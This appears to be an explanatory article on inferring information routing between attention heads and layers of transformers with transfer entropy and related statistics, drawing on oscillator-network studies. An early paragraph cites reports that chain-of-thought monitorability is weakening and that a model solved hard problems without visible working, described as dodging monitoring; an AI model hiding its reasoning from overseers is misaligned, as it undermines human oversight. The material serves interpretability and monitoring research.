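# Mapping information flow between components of large neural networks, and telling routing from shared activation drift

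## What it means to say that one component sends information to another

Information-flow mapping is the attempt to find out which parts of a neural network pass information to which other parts while the network runs. The result is a graph whose nodes are components. A component is any part of the network that the researcher treats as one unit, such as an attention head or a whole layer. An arrow from component A to component B stands for a routing claim, which is that information passes from A to B and the two are not merely active at related times. Physicists and neuroscientists drew such graphs for coupled oscillators and brains before anyone drew them for language models. They worked from recordings, using two statistics called delayed mutual information and transfer entropy. When the activity of many components rises and falls together, both statistics can produce an arrow between two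 components that exchanged no information.

Evidence from inside a model has become more valuable as models write down less of their reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was able to solve mathematics problems in the institute's tests without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes.

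### How a transformer moves information

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual kind is "decoder-only", which means the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones.

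*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers in terms of the residual stream, a running vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. The vector initially depends only on the token and, in many models, its position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and writes to it. "Reading" here means multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writing" means adding a result back to it.

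A layer has two parts. Its feedforward block works on one position at a time. Its attention heads, several of them side by side, carry material from one position to another. At position i, a head computes

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where x_j is the residual stream at position j as the layer receives it, W_OV is a matrix fixed in training, and the attention weights a_ij are positive and sum to one. The head gets these weights by comparing a "query" vector computed at position i with a "key" vector computed at each position j. So the weights settle where the head takes material from, and the matrix settles what it takes. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare heads to routers for this reason. In their example the token "bridge" begins with a generic meaning, and heads bring in "Golden Gate" from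 tokens further back.

Attention heads send information to each other only through the residual stream. A head in the first layer adds a vector to the stream, and the matrices of a head in the second layer extract information from it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses this two-layer case as its basic example of heads interacting. One can calculate from the weights alone how well two heads fit together. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard score, which is the size of the product of the two heads' W_OV matrices divided by the product of the matrices' individual sizes. A high score means that the later head would pick up much of what the earlier head writes. The weights alone cannot show whether the earlier head writes anything useful to the later head on a particular text.

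The architecture rules out some links. As Beckmann and Queloz note, a head in layer 3 can draw only on what the residual streams contain when they reach layer 3. Within one run of the model, then, heads in the same layer cannot send information to each other, and no information can travel to a lower layer or an earlier token. The only route back to lower layers is through the chosen token, which becomes input to the next run. But a model with 32 layers of 32 heads still has about half a million pairs in which one head sits above the other, and the architecture permits a link in every pair because all the heads use the same residual stream. A researcher might therefore want to use a statistic computed from recorded activity to pick out the pairs worth a closer look.

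### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

The statistics in question start from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record the value of a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable that never changes has an entropy of zero. Mutual information is the number of bits saved by recording two variables, X and Y, together instead of separately, I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). It is also the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the same quantity when a third variable, Z, is already known.

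Suppose a researcher records whether each of two heads, A and B, has a large ("high") or small ("low") output on each of 1,000 tokens. Half the tokens are code and half are prose. Each head is high on 90% of the code tokens and 10% of the prose tokens, and neither head affects the other.

| Tokens | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (500) | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
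| Prose (500) | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All (1,000) | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

In the bottom row, each head is high half the time, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. The four joint outcomes have probabilities 0.41, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.41, which give a joint entropy of 1.68 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1.68 = 0.32 bits, a substantial relation. Among the code tokens alone, head B is high on 90% of the tokens where A is high (405 of 450) and on 90% of those where A is low (45 of 50). Once we know that a token is code, knowing the state of A doesn't help us guess the state of B. The same is true in the prose row, so the mutual information conditional on the type of text is exactly zero.

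Conditioning on one source can raise or lower the mutual information between another source and a target. It removes redundancy, which is information about the target that is available from either source alone, as when both sources are copies of the same signal. It adds synergy, which is information about the target that is available only from the two sources together, as when heads A and B behave like independent fair coins and a third head is high exactly when they differ.

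### Bringing in time

Mutual information is symmetric: I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and nothing in it points from A to B. The obvious repair is to shift one signal in time. Write x_t for the activity of A at time t and y_t for that of B. Delayed mutual information is

$$I(x_t\,;\,y_{t+d})$$

that is, how much the present of A reveals about B a fixed lag d later. Vastano and Swinney (1988), in *Information transport in spatiotemporal systems*, used it to detect what they called information transport between separate points of a chaotic system. If the quantity peaks at some lag, one can divide the distance between the two points by that lag and call the result the speed at which information travels.

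That reading runs into trouble, and it did so early. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, the paper that introduced transfer entropy in 2000, recalls an example in which such a speed would imply faster-than-light communication. Much of what the two points had in common came from their common history, and nothing needed to travel between them at all. Schreiber's remedy was to ask what the past of A adds for someone who already knows the past of B. In its simplest form, transfer entropy from A to B is

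$$T_{A\to B} = I(y_{t+1}\,;\,x_t \mid y_t) = H(y_{t+1}\mid y_t) - H(y_{t+1}\mid y_t, x_t)$$

Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information, despite its name. If A is a fair coin at every step and B copies A's last value correctly 90% of the time, the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero because A does not depend on B.

One of Schreiber's tests shows why the conditioning matters. It used a row of 100 units in which each unit drove only its neighbour on one side. At a certain coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. The units then produced and exchanged no information, and transfer entropy was zero, but delayed mutual information between neighbours was one bit. At the other coupling strengths, transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was also consistent with zero, while delayed mutual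 information was often positive in both directions.

The simple formula uses only one past value of B, which is often not enough. If B depends on its own state several steps back, some of that dependence can look like a contribution from A. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) say in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* that one should in principle condition on B's entire past, though researchers in practice use a finite stretch of it.

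Economists had a closely related measure, Granger causality, decades earlier. It compares two linear regressions, one that predicts B from its own past and one that predicts B from the pasts of both A and B. The measure is the natural logarithm of the first regression's error variance divided by the second's. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that Granger causality is exactly twice the transfer entropy when all the signals are jointly Gaussian. So if adding A's past cuts the error variance by a quarter, the Granger measure is ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, and the transfer entropy is 0.14 nats, or 0.21 bits. Regressions take little compute, and statisticians know how the Granger measure behaves in large samples when there is no link. For signals that are not Gaussian, a non-zero Granger measure still implies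 a non-zero transfer entropy, but the factor of two no longer holds.

Researchers then began to treat the two statistics as measures of routing itself. Kirst, Timme and Battaglia did so for networks of oscillators in *Dynamic information routing in complex networks* (2015), and researchers studying language models have borrowed from that tradition.

### Related, predictive, causal

Talk of information flow tends to run together three statements about a pair of components:

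- A and B are related: their activity is not independent.
- A helps predict B: knowing A's past improves a forecast of B that already uses B's own past.
- Changing A changes B: if someone sets A to a different value and leaves the rest alone, B comes out different.

Mutual information, with or without a delay, indicates whether A and B are related. Transfer entropy indicates whether A helps predict B. Neither establishes that changing A changes B. Lizier and Prokopenko stress that transfer entropy still measures observed correlation, even though it has a direction and takes account of the past. Barnett and colleagues say much the same of Granger causality, whose name can mislead. They write that one can identify a system's physical causal structure without ambiguity only by disturbing the system and watching what happens.

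A causal link between two components does not always show up as a predictive one. Lizier and Prokopenko showed this with a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each either 0 or 1 and that all update at once by a fixed rule from their own state and their two neighbours' states. Under the rule they chose, number 54 in the standard list, large stretches of the row fall into a pattern that repeats every four steps. Inside such a stretch, the transfer entropy between neighbours is almost zero, because a cell's own past is enough to predict its next state. But flipping a neighbour would have changed the cell, so Ay and Polani's measure "information flow", which is based on interventions, finds strong causal effects there.

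The averages over the whole automaton differ too. Transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour is 0.080 bits. It rises to 0.193 bits when also conditioned on the neighbour's other source, because of synergy between the two sources. The interventional measure gives 0.523 bits. All three figures are correct measurements of different quantities.

Of the three statements, a routing claim needs the causal one. If B would have done exactly the same whatever A had done, then nothing passed from A to B, however well A predicts B. But the causal statement is not quite enough by itself. If a head writes the same vector at every token of every text, removing it might disrupt every layer above it, yet its output carries no information because a constant has zero entropy. A routing claim therefore requires that A's activity varies in ordinary use and that this variation makes a difference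 to B.

Lizier and Prokopenko recommend first finding a component's causal sources, then using transfer entropy to measure how much each one contributes. With half a million pairs of heads to consider, many researchers will prefer the reverse order, computing the statistics from recordings and then intervening only on the promising pairs. That seems reasonable as long as they treat the first pass as a list of candidates, which may miss a link like the one in the cellular automaton example.

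### Two heads and one common signal

Heads A and B both respond to code but have no effect on each other. Suppose A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 20, and that A goes high at the first token of a block of code while B goes high one token later. At that first token, B's own past gives no hint that B is about to change, but A's state does. Knowing A therefore improves the forecast of B, so the transfer entropy from A to B is positive. Knowing B adds almost nothing to the forecast of A, because A always changes first. The result looks like a one-way link from A to B, with a plausible lag and in a direction the architecture allows, even though A does not affect B.

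Schreiber had met the same difficulty in a recording of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing. Delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of resolutions. But Schreiber acknowledged that both signals might be responding to a common external trigger. If the trigger is known and has been recorded, one can condition on it as well, which gives conditional transfer entropy, also called causation entropy. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that even in networks as simple as trees, transfer entropy without appropriate conditioning yields many links that do not exist.

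In the example, conditioning on when the code began would remove the false arrow, but the researcher has to think of doing so. In a transformer, the common signal could be the type of text, the position in the document, gradual growth in the size of the residual stream, or something nobody has named. Hundreds of heads may follow it at once because they all read from the same stream. Shared activation dynamics are changes in activation common to many components at once, whatever their cause. Collective activation drift is the slow part of these changes, such as a trend with token position. An intervention does not require the researcher to identify the cause. If A's output on the code is replaced with its output on a page of prose, B will still go high one token into the block, exactly as before.

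## The model case: routing in networks of coupled oscillators

A researcher who has only a recording has to guess which part comes from signals and which from motion that all the units share. Kirst and colleagues avoided this by studying networks whose equations of motion they could write down. They calculated the shared motion and derived the delayed mutual information and transfer entropy between any two units. When they tested the theory on a pair of units, the calculated direction of information flow correctly predicted whether a signal would get through. Mapping a transformer in the same way requires understanding why that worked.

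Each unit is an oscillator, which repeats the same cycle. Kirst and colleagues simulated rhythmic populations of neurons, genes whose products rise and fall in turn, and more abstract oscillators. A single number, the phase, gives a unit's place in its cycle, running from 0 to 2π radians and then starting again.

### The reference state and the fluctuations

When the units affect each other only weakly, the phase φ_i of unit i obeys

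$$\frac{d\phi_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}(\phi_i - \phi_j) + \varsigma_i\,\xi_i$$

Here ω_i is the unit's natural speed. The coupling function γ_ij gives how much unit j speeds up or slows down unit i, and it depends only on the difference between their phases. The last term is random noise ξ_i with strength ς_i. In this theory, the noise stands for the signals that reach each unit from outside, which are the information that the network has to route.

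Without noise, many of these networks settle into a phase-locked state, in which all the units turn at the same speed and keep fixed phase differences. This is an example of a reference state, the collective motion that would occur without noise or signals. Kirst and colleagues write each phase as the sum of a reference part and a fluctuation. The reference part is perfectly predictable, so any information the units exchange must be in the fluctuations. The method needs some noise because, as *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) points out, transfer entropy between two oscillators falls to zero once they synchronise.

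The next step is to assume that the fluctuations are small. Any smooth curve looks straight from close up, so near the reference state only the slope of the coupling function matters. For two units, the fluctuations then obey

$$\frac{d\phi_1}{dt} = g_1(\phi_1 - \phi_2) + \varsigma_1\xi_1, \qquad \frac{d\phi_2}{dt} = g_2(\phi_2 - \phi_1) + \varsigma_2\xi_2$$

where φ_1 and φ_2 now stand for the fluctuations alone. The number g_1 is the slope of unit 1's coupling function at the locked phase difference, and g_2 is the same for unit 2. These are the effective couplings. If g_1 is strongly negative, then unit 1 slows down whenever it gets ahead of unit 2 and speeds up whenever it falls behind. If g_1 is zero, unit 1 ignores small disturbances in unit 2, even though a connection exists and may exert a steady pull. A different reference state has different phase differences, which fall on different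 parts of the same curve, so the effective couplings can change while the wiring stays the same.

Linear equations with random noise have an exact solution, which gives the joint probability of unit i's phase now and unit j's phase a lag d later. The delayed mutual information dMI_ij(d) follows from this joint probability. Conditioning on unit j's present phase as well gives the delayed transfer entropy. Kirst and colleagues found that these formulas agreed well with estimates from simulated recordings.

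A curve is not yet an arrow. Since delayed mutual information is often positive in both directions, Kirst and colleagues look at the asymmetry between them. They add up the curve over all positive lags, do the same with the units exchanged, and subtract:

$$\delta MI_{i,j} = \int_0^\infty dMI_{ij}(d)\,dd \;-\; \int_0^\infty dMI_{ji}(d)\,dd$$

A positive value means sharing runs mainly from i to j. They define the same difference for transfer entropy and call the set of differences for all pairs an information routing pattern. One drawback is that two units that exchange a lot of information equally in both directions get no arrow.

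### Two identical units, one direction of flow

The clearest example has two identical populations of neurons, units 1 and 2, each connected to the other in the same way. Without noise, this symmetrical network has two stable phase-locked states, α and β, both asymmetrical. In state α, the coupling function is steep at unit 1's phase difference and nearly flat at unit 2's. When noise is added, unit 2 therefore drifts under its own noise, while unit 1 keeps correcting its phase relative to unit 2, so information flows from unit 2 to unit 1.

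In state β, the two units swap roles, and information flows from unit 1 to unit 2. A strong enough pulse can push the network from one state into the other, which reverses the flow without changing any connection.

It helps to put in numbers. Suppose g_1 = −1 and g_2 = 0 per unit of time, and both units receive equally strong noise. Kirst and colleagues' formula for the lag at which sharing peaks is

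$$d^* = \frac{1}{g_1+g_2}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\left(\frac{g_2}{g_1}\right)^2\right)\right]$$

With these values it comes to −ln(1/2), which is ln 2, or about 0.69.

We can see where this comes from by asking how far unit 1's phase after a lag d will be from unit 2's phase now. Leave out the constant offset, and let σ² be the variance of the gap between the units at a single moment. The variance across the lag is then

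$$\sigma^2\,(d - 1 + 2e^{-d})$$

The 2e^(−d) term shrinks as unit 1 approaches unit 2's current position, while the d term grows because new noise keeps moving both units. Their sum is smallest when 2e^(−d) = 1, which gives d = ln 2. Mutual information peaks at this lag because a smaller variance means more mutual information. From unit 1 now to unit 2 later, the variance is σ²(1 + d), which only grows with the lag.

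The table gives the values of both measures in bits, for a noise level at which σ is 0.01 radians.

| Lag | Delayed mutual information, 2 to 1 | Delayed mutual information, 1 to 2 | Transfer entropy, 2 to 1 | Transfer entropy, 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 7.51 | 6.87 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1.26 | 7.39 | 6.66 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.08 | 6.46 | 0.34 | 0 |

Unit 1 has no effect on unit 2 here, yet the delayed mutual information from unit 1 to unit 2 is more than six bits at every lag in the table. The direction of influence shows up only as a difference of less than one bit between the values for the two directions. Transfer entropy from unit 1 to unit 2, by contrast, is exactly zero.

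The two measures also peak at different lags, 0.69 and 1.26. The equations contain no delay, so unit 1 starts to respond to unit 2 immediately. The lags reflect how long unit 1 takes to catch up, not a travel time, so they cannot be converted into a speed of the kind that Vastano and Swinney calculated.

Checking which unit is ahead in its cycle also does not reliably identify the sender. Kirst and colleagues note that a leading oscillator can pull a lagging one along, but a lagging oscillator can also push the leading one to restore the distance between them, as happens in their two-unit example. *Transmission delays and frequency detuning can regulate information flow between brain regions* reports a similar result from simulations of brain regions. The faster population led in phase but was not always the source of the information, and the direction of flow depended on the delay in the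 connection. When the receiver runs ahead of the driver, even Granger causality, which takes account of the past, may give the wrong direction, as Matias, Gollo and colleagues (2015) warn in *Reconstructing the directionality of coupling between cortical populations with negative phase lag*.

### The common phase

The delayed mutual information is so large, even in the direction in which nothing flows, because the two units share a phase that no force holds in place. Turning both units forward by the same angle changes neither the difference between them nor the forces on them, so nothing pulls the pair back. Under noise, the shared phase therefore drifts around the circle, and after a long time it is equally likely to be anywhere.

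Kirst and colleagues deal with this by describing the network with one average phase and a set of phase differences. The differences settle into a stable bell-shaped distribution around their locked values, while the average phase spreads out evenly. As a result, any one unit's phase is completely unpredictable by itself, but once we know it, we know roughly where all the others are. This accounts for the 7.25 bits at zero lag. The theory removes the steady rotation and the fixed offsets, neither of which affects the mutual information, but leaves the wandering common phase in the signals.

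Transfer entropy removes the common phase because it conditions on the receiver's present phase, which already shows how far the whole network has drifted around the circle. It then equals the mutual information between the receiver's current phase difference from the sender and the receiver's phase change during the lag. A unit that is behind its sender tends to speed up, and transfer entropy measures how reliably it does so. In the small-noise theory, with the ratio of the noise strengths fixed, transfer entropy doesn't depend on the overall noise level, but delayed mutual information does. Ten times as much noise would lower every figure in the two mutual information columns by about 3.3 bits and leave the transfer entropy columns unchanged.

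The common phase is this model's closest analogue to collective activation drift in a transformer, because it is slow and shared by every unit. But it is unusually harmless, because it shifts every phase by the same amount and the coupling depends only on phase differences, so one known phase is enough to cancel it exactly. Transformer heads may each follow a shared trend with a different strength and delay, in which case one head's past is not enough to remove the trend from the others.

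### One local change, two distant modules

Larger networks often consist of modules, groups of units that are connected more strongly to each other than to units in other groups. If the units of a module are phase-locked, the whole module behaves like a single oscillator with a collective phase. Kirst and colleagues showed that the equations for these collective phases have the same form as the equations for single units. The formulas for delayed mutual information and transfer entropy therefore also apply to modules, and to modules of modules.

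They then made small changes inside one module and watched the flow between modules. In a network with two modules, raising the natural frequency of a single oscillator by about 0.3% reversed the flow between them. In a network with three modules, A, B and C, strengthening one connection between two units inside A from 0.3 to 1.7 reversed the flow between B and C, although they had changed nothing in B, in C, or in the connections between them. Both reversals were abrupt.

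The explanation is the same as for two units. The change in A alters A's collective speed, its response to the other modules, and the noise it passes on. The three modules then lock at new phase differences, and B and C end up on different parts of their coupling curves.

If a researcher alters one component and the information flow between two others changes, the information did not necessarily pass through the altered component. In the three-module network, A influenced the flow between B and C by shifting the state of the whole network, not by relaying information between them.

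Another network had three modules with two stable states each, which makes eight combinations. Each combination gave at least one routing pattern, and some gave several. In one of them the modules never locked, and the arrows changed during a cycle. One fixed set of connections can therefore have many correct maps, each correct only for the state in which it was recorded.

A recording that mixes states can hide the direction of information flow. When Kirst and colleagues increased the noise in the two-unit network tenfold, their formula overestimated the delayed mutual information but still gave the right direction. When they then doubled that noise, the network began to jump between states α and β. The delayed mutual information curve became roughly an average of the two states' curves and showed no clear direction, even though information was flowing one way or the other most of the time.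 They could recover the separate curves by sorting the recording by state.

### Injecting a signal

The results so far are statistical calculations, so Kirst and colleagues tested whether real signals travel in the calculated direction by injecting one into the two-unit network. They briefly sped up unit 1 and measured the speed of unit 2 shortly after the input began, in 10,000 simulated samples.

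In state α, where the theory predicts that information flows only from unit 2 to unit 1, the speeds of unit 2 looked almost the same as with no input. In state β, where it predicts flow from unit 1 to unit 2, the speeds shifted visibly. So one could detect the signal by watching unit 2 only in state β.

A strong pulse to unit 2 can switch the network from state α to state β. In another run, Kirst and colleagues started the network in α and sent two ordinary signals to unit 1, with a strong pulse to unit 2 between them. The first signal left no visible trace in unit 2, but the second, sent after the switch to β, reached it.

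The experiment supports a full routing claim because the researchers changed one unit and observed another. It also shows that routing depends on the network's state, which a strong intervention can change. In state α, an ordinary signal to unit 1 correctly suggests that unit 1 is not sending anything to unit 2. After the pulse changes the state, the same test gives the opposite result. A researcher who wants to know which routes were in use during a recording therefore has to keep the test signal too weak to change the state.

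Kirst and colleagues write that the role of collective dynamics in biological information routing is still speculative. Their own evidence comes from simulations.

### Reading direction from a peak alone

Battaglia, one of the three authors, later co-wrote *Directed flow of information in chimera states* (Deschle, Daffertshofer and colleagues, 2019), which used delayed mutual information with much less theory behind it. The study simulated two groups of 128 oscillators. Coupling was stronger within each group than between them, and the coupling between groups was on average the same in both directions. For some settings such a network enters a chimera state, in which one group is synchronised and the other is not, although nothing in the wiring singles out either group.

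They recorded only the moments at which each oscillator passed the start of its cycle, much as neuroscientists record the spikes of neurons. The delayed mutual information peaked at nearly the same lags as with the full phases, and the shorter recordings take far less time to process. They left out transfer entropy because estimating it reliably requires more data.

Within each group, sharing was highest at zero lag. Between the groups, it was highest at a nonzero lag in every setting Deschle and colleagues tried, with the desynchronised group ahead. They concluded that the desynchronised group was driving the synchronised one.

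That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a fixed phase difference alone could produce such a peak. In the same study, the peak lag rose almost linearly with the phase difference between the groups and hardly depended on how much more synchronised one group was than the other. Similarly, if two church clocks strike every hour and one always strikes a minute late, their strikes match best at a lag of one minute, even if the clocks aren't connected. The lag is also ambiguous because the rhythms repeat, so one that is a tenth of a cycle ahead is also nine tenths of a cycle behind.

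The model couples the two groups, so they do influence each other. Because the wiring is symmetrical, any lasting one-way flow would have to come from the state of the network, as Deschle and colleagues argue. But in Kirst and colleagues' theory, a constant phase difference does not affect the mutual information, and the lagging unit can be the sender. The chimera study has no injected signal that could show which group is sending, so I would take the direction it reports to mean only that one group is ahead of the other in phase.

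Computing transfer entropy pair by pair doesn't remove the problem. Seif and Zarei (2026), in *Synchronization, Collective Oscillations, and Information Flow in Duplex Networks*, study two layers of oscillators. Each oscillator is connected to all the others in its own layer and to one partner in the other layer. They estimate transfer entropy from the simulated phases and compare it with estimates made after shifting the sender's signal by a random amount of time. In a layer of N oscillators, each one supplies only 1/N of the coupling term, and the rest comes from the layer as a whole. Shifting the signal breaks both the link between two oscillators and their common link to the layer. A pair within a layer could therefore pass the test mainly because the rest of the layer influences both oscillators.

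### Which conditions a transformer lacks

Kirst and colleagues can trust the directions of information flow they infer for three reasons. They know the equations, so they can calculate what each curve should look like and compare it with the simulation. They know the reference state, so they can separate it from the fluctuations before they measure anything. And in the networks they analyse most closely, each unit receives its own independent noise. This independence is easy to overlook but important, because if unit 2's noise reaches no other unit directly, any trace of it in unit 1 must have come through unit 2.

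A trained transformer meets the first condition in part. Its weights are all available, and one can calculate exactly how a small change in one head would affect another on a given text. What nobody has is a formula that goes from the weights to the delayed mutual information or transfer entropy one should expect over a whole collection of texts. The other conditions mostly fail:

- A transformer has no natural reference state. Oscillators keep turning when the signals stop, but a transformer without a text computes nothing. A researcher can subtract an average over many texts, but another choice of texts would give another average.
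- The inputs to different heads are not independent. In ordinary use a transformer adds no noise of its own inside a run, so the same tokens give the same activations, apart from rounding. All the variation comes from the text, and it reaches every head through the same residual stream. No head has a private source of noise whose traces one could look for elsewhere.
- The fluctuations are not small. A change from prose to code can take a head from almost no output to a large one. The effective couplings on one text may be a poor guide to those on another.
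- The statistics change along the text. Later tokens have more earlier tokens to draw on, and the subject can change at any point. Kirst and colleagues met a milder version of this when the reference state itself moved through a cycle. They ran 1.2 million simulations from the same starting point and compared them at the same moment, instead of averaging over time. The equivalent for a transformer would be to compare many texts at the same token position.
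- One number does not describe a head. A phase captures nearly everything relevant about a weakly coupled oscillator, whereas a head's output is a long vector, and its size may reveal little about its content. Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. Battaglia, Witt, Wolf and Geisel (2012) warned in *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits* that transfer entropy between the collective signals of brain areas does not describe how those areas transmit information, because individual nerve cells carry it in their spikes.

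The measure of direction is also much less useful in a transformer. Two oscillators can influence each other, and the measure shows which influence dominates. In a transformer, the architecture allows influence only from lower layers to higher ones within a run. If the text is fixed in advance, a higher layer also cannot affect a lower layer at a later token, because the tokens the model chooses never enter the text. Any arrow from a higher layer to a lower one is then false, and its size gives a rough idea of how large an arrow shared dynamics can produce.

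A transformer is easier to study than a brain or a living cell in that a researcher can run the same text twice, change a single head's output in the second run, and compare every activation downstream of it. Injecting a signal requires no reference state or independent noise, so it carries over to transformers more directly than the rest of Kirst and colleagues' work.

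## Choosing the components, the signal and the meaning of time in a transformer

Anyone mapping a transformer has to choose the nodes, the signal and the meaning of time, and these choices determine which arrows can appear on the map. A researcher studying oscillators has little to decide, because each unit is a node, its phase is the signal, and time is ordinary time.

### Components

Attention heads are the usual choice of component. Each has its own matrices, so researchers can replace one head's output without intervening on the others, which makes claims about heads easy to test. But training does not necessarily give each head a single function. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weights of attention layers into specialised pieces and finds that a piece usually spans several heads. One function shared across heads is moving information from the previous token.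 If four heads do this together, a map of heads shows four weak sources instead of one strong one. Conditioning on three of them may then make the fourth appear to send nothing, because its output is redundant.

Heads also predict each other well in general. In *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026), regressions on about 30,000 tokens per model used five other heads to predict a head's key vectors, and explained 76% of the variance on average (R² = 0.76). For some heads, the best single predictor was in the same layer, where no information can pass from one head to another.

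A map of layers is much smaller, since 32 layers make only 496 pairs. But "layer 12" can mean either what layer 12 adds to the residual stream or the whole stream after layer 12, which still contains what layers 1 to 11 added. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, recorded the whole stream in Llama 3.1 8B twice per layer and correlated each of its 4,096 coordinates with the same coordinate at the next recording point. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth.

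Upper layers can correlate highly without depending heavily on each other. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports experiments that skipped one layer at a time and measured the change in the layers above. Layers in the second half of the model had little influence on what later layers computed. Simple addition is enough to produce high correlations. If a layer adds something unrelated to a coordinate, with 56% as much variance as the coordinate already has, the old and new values still correlate at 0.8.

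In mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many feedforward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. An expert is a natural choice of component, but it has no output on most tokens, and the researcher must decide whether to count that as zero or as missing. If it counts as zero, the signal mostly records the router's choices. Routers in different layers may make similar choices because they respond to the same kind of text.

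The remaining option is to map learned features. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a model can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap, so a single coordinate rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite the stream as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Arrows between such features are easier to interpret than arrows between heads, but two layers with 32,000 features each make about a billion pairs.

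The list of features is also incomplete. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, removed every active feature from stretches of text in five models, and the correlation between activations at different tokens fell by only 44% to 68%. Unlike a head, a feature is not a part of the network but a direction that any lower component can write along, so an arrow between two features doesn't show which heads sent the signal.

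Attention heads seem the best starting point for routing claims because researchers can intervene on them directly. If several heads share a function, researchers can merge them into one component.

### The signal

Many researchers reduce a head's output vector to its length, the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. This can go wrong even when a head outputs only two numbers. Suppose head B reads the first number and ignores the second.

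| What head A does | Output on half the tokens | Output on the other half | Norm | What head B receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the first number | (3, 0) | (−3, 0) | Always 3 | 3 or −3 |
| Switches the second number on and off | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | 1 or 4.1 | Always 1 |

When A flips the sign of the first number, B may copy the sign perfectly, which is one full bit of information. The norm never changes, so its entropy and every measure computed from it are zero. When A switches the second number on and off, the norm varies a lot but B receives a constant. If the second number marks text inside quotation marks, A's norm will be related to the norm of any other head whose output grows there, even one that receives nothing from A.

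*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head in a way that makes the problem general. One can split the matrix W_OV into a set of channels. Channel j picks up the part of the incoming vector h that lies along a direction v_j, multiplies it by a fixed strength w_j, and writes the result along another direction o_j. The output directions are at right angles, so for a head that attends to a single token,

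$$\lVert \text{output} \rVert^2 = \sum_j w_j^2\,(v_j \cdot h)^2$$

The squares remove the signs, and the sum removes any record of which channel was active.

A projection keeps one direction and discards the rest. If the claim is that A sends something to B, it makes sense to use the directions that B's matrices read. The researcher can fix these from the weights before looking at any recording. Searching through thousands of directions for one that produces an arrow from A to B will probably turn one up by chance. The drawback of using B's matrices is that each receiver may need a different projection of the same sender.

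The model rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, so the same output from A has about a tenth of the effect when the stream vector is ten times longer. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the stream's values grow with depth. Dividing A's output by the length of the stream vector where B reads it gives a better idea of what B receives.

Attention weights are another possible signal, but they leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. A weight of 0.9 on a token whose vector x_j W_OV has length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a token where that length is 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as much. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) nevertheless treats the weight a_ij as the proportion of information that token i retrieves from token j.

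Keeping the whole vector avoids these losses but needs far more data, since even the output of one head in Llama 3.1 8B can vary in 128 independent directions. Some reduction is therefore usually unavoidable. Replacing vectors with norms or projections can lower the true mutual information between two heads but cannot raise it. It can, however, raise the transfer entropy from head A to head B, because it also removes part of B's own past. Suppose that when B's output points in a certain direction, it tends to be long at the next token, and that A's output happens to be long whenever B's points in that direction. If only lengths are kept, A's output helps predict B's next length, even though it would add nothing to a prediction from whole vectors, so transfer entropy falsely indicates flow from A to B.

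### Counting time in tokens

If one step of time is one token, each head has a series of values along the text, much like a recording from a brain area, and a past to condition on. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, reducing each head or layer to a single number. It uses a lag of one token and a formula for Gaussian signals, and drops pairs with fewer than five time steps. Five steps give only four transitions, which are not enough to fit a Gaussian distribution to the four quantities in the calculation: the value of each of the two components now and one token later.

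Longer texts help less than their length suggests, because neighbouring tokens are not independent observations. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how long activations stay similar. They centred and scaled the activation vectors φ of each layer, then took the average dot product between two positions τ tokens apart:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\right]$$

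In the deeper layers this correlation faded more slowly with distance. To find out why, they trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which hidden variables each govern a block of 2, 4, 8 or more tokens. The deeper layers kept encoding a variable until its block ended, and the correlation fell in steps at lags matching the block lengths. In ordinary text, a topic or style could act as such a variable.

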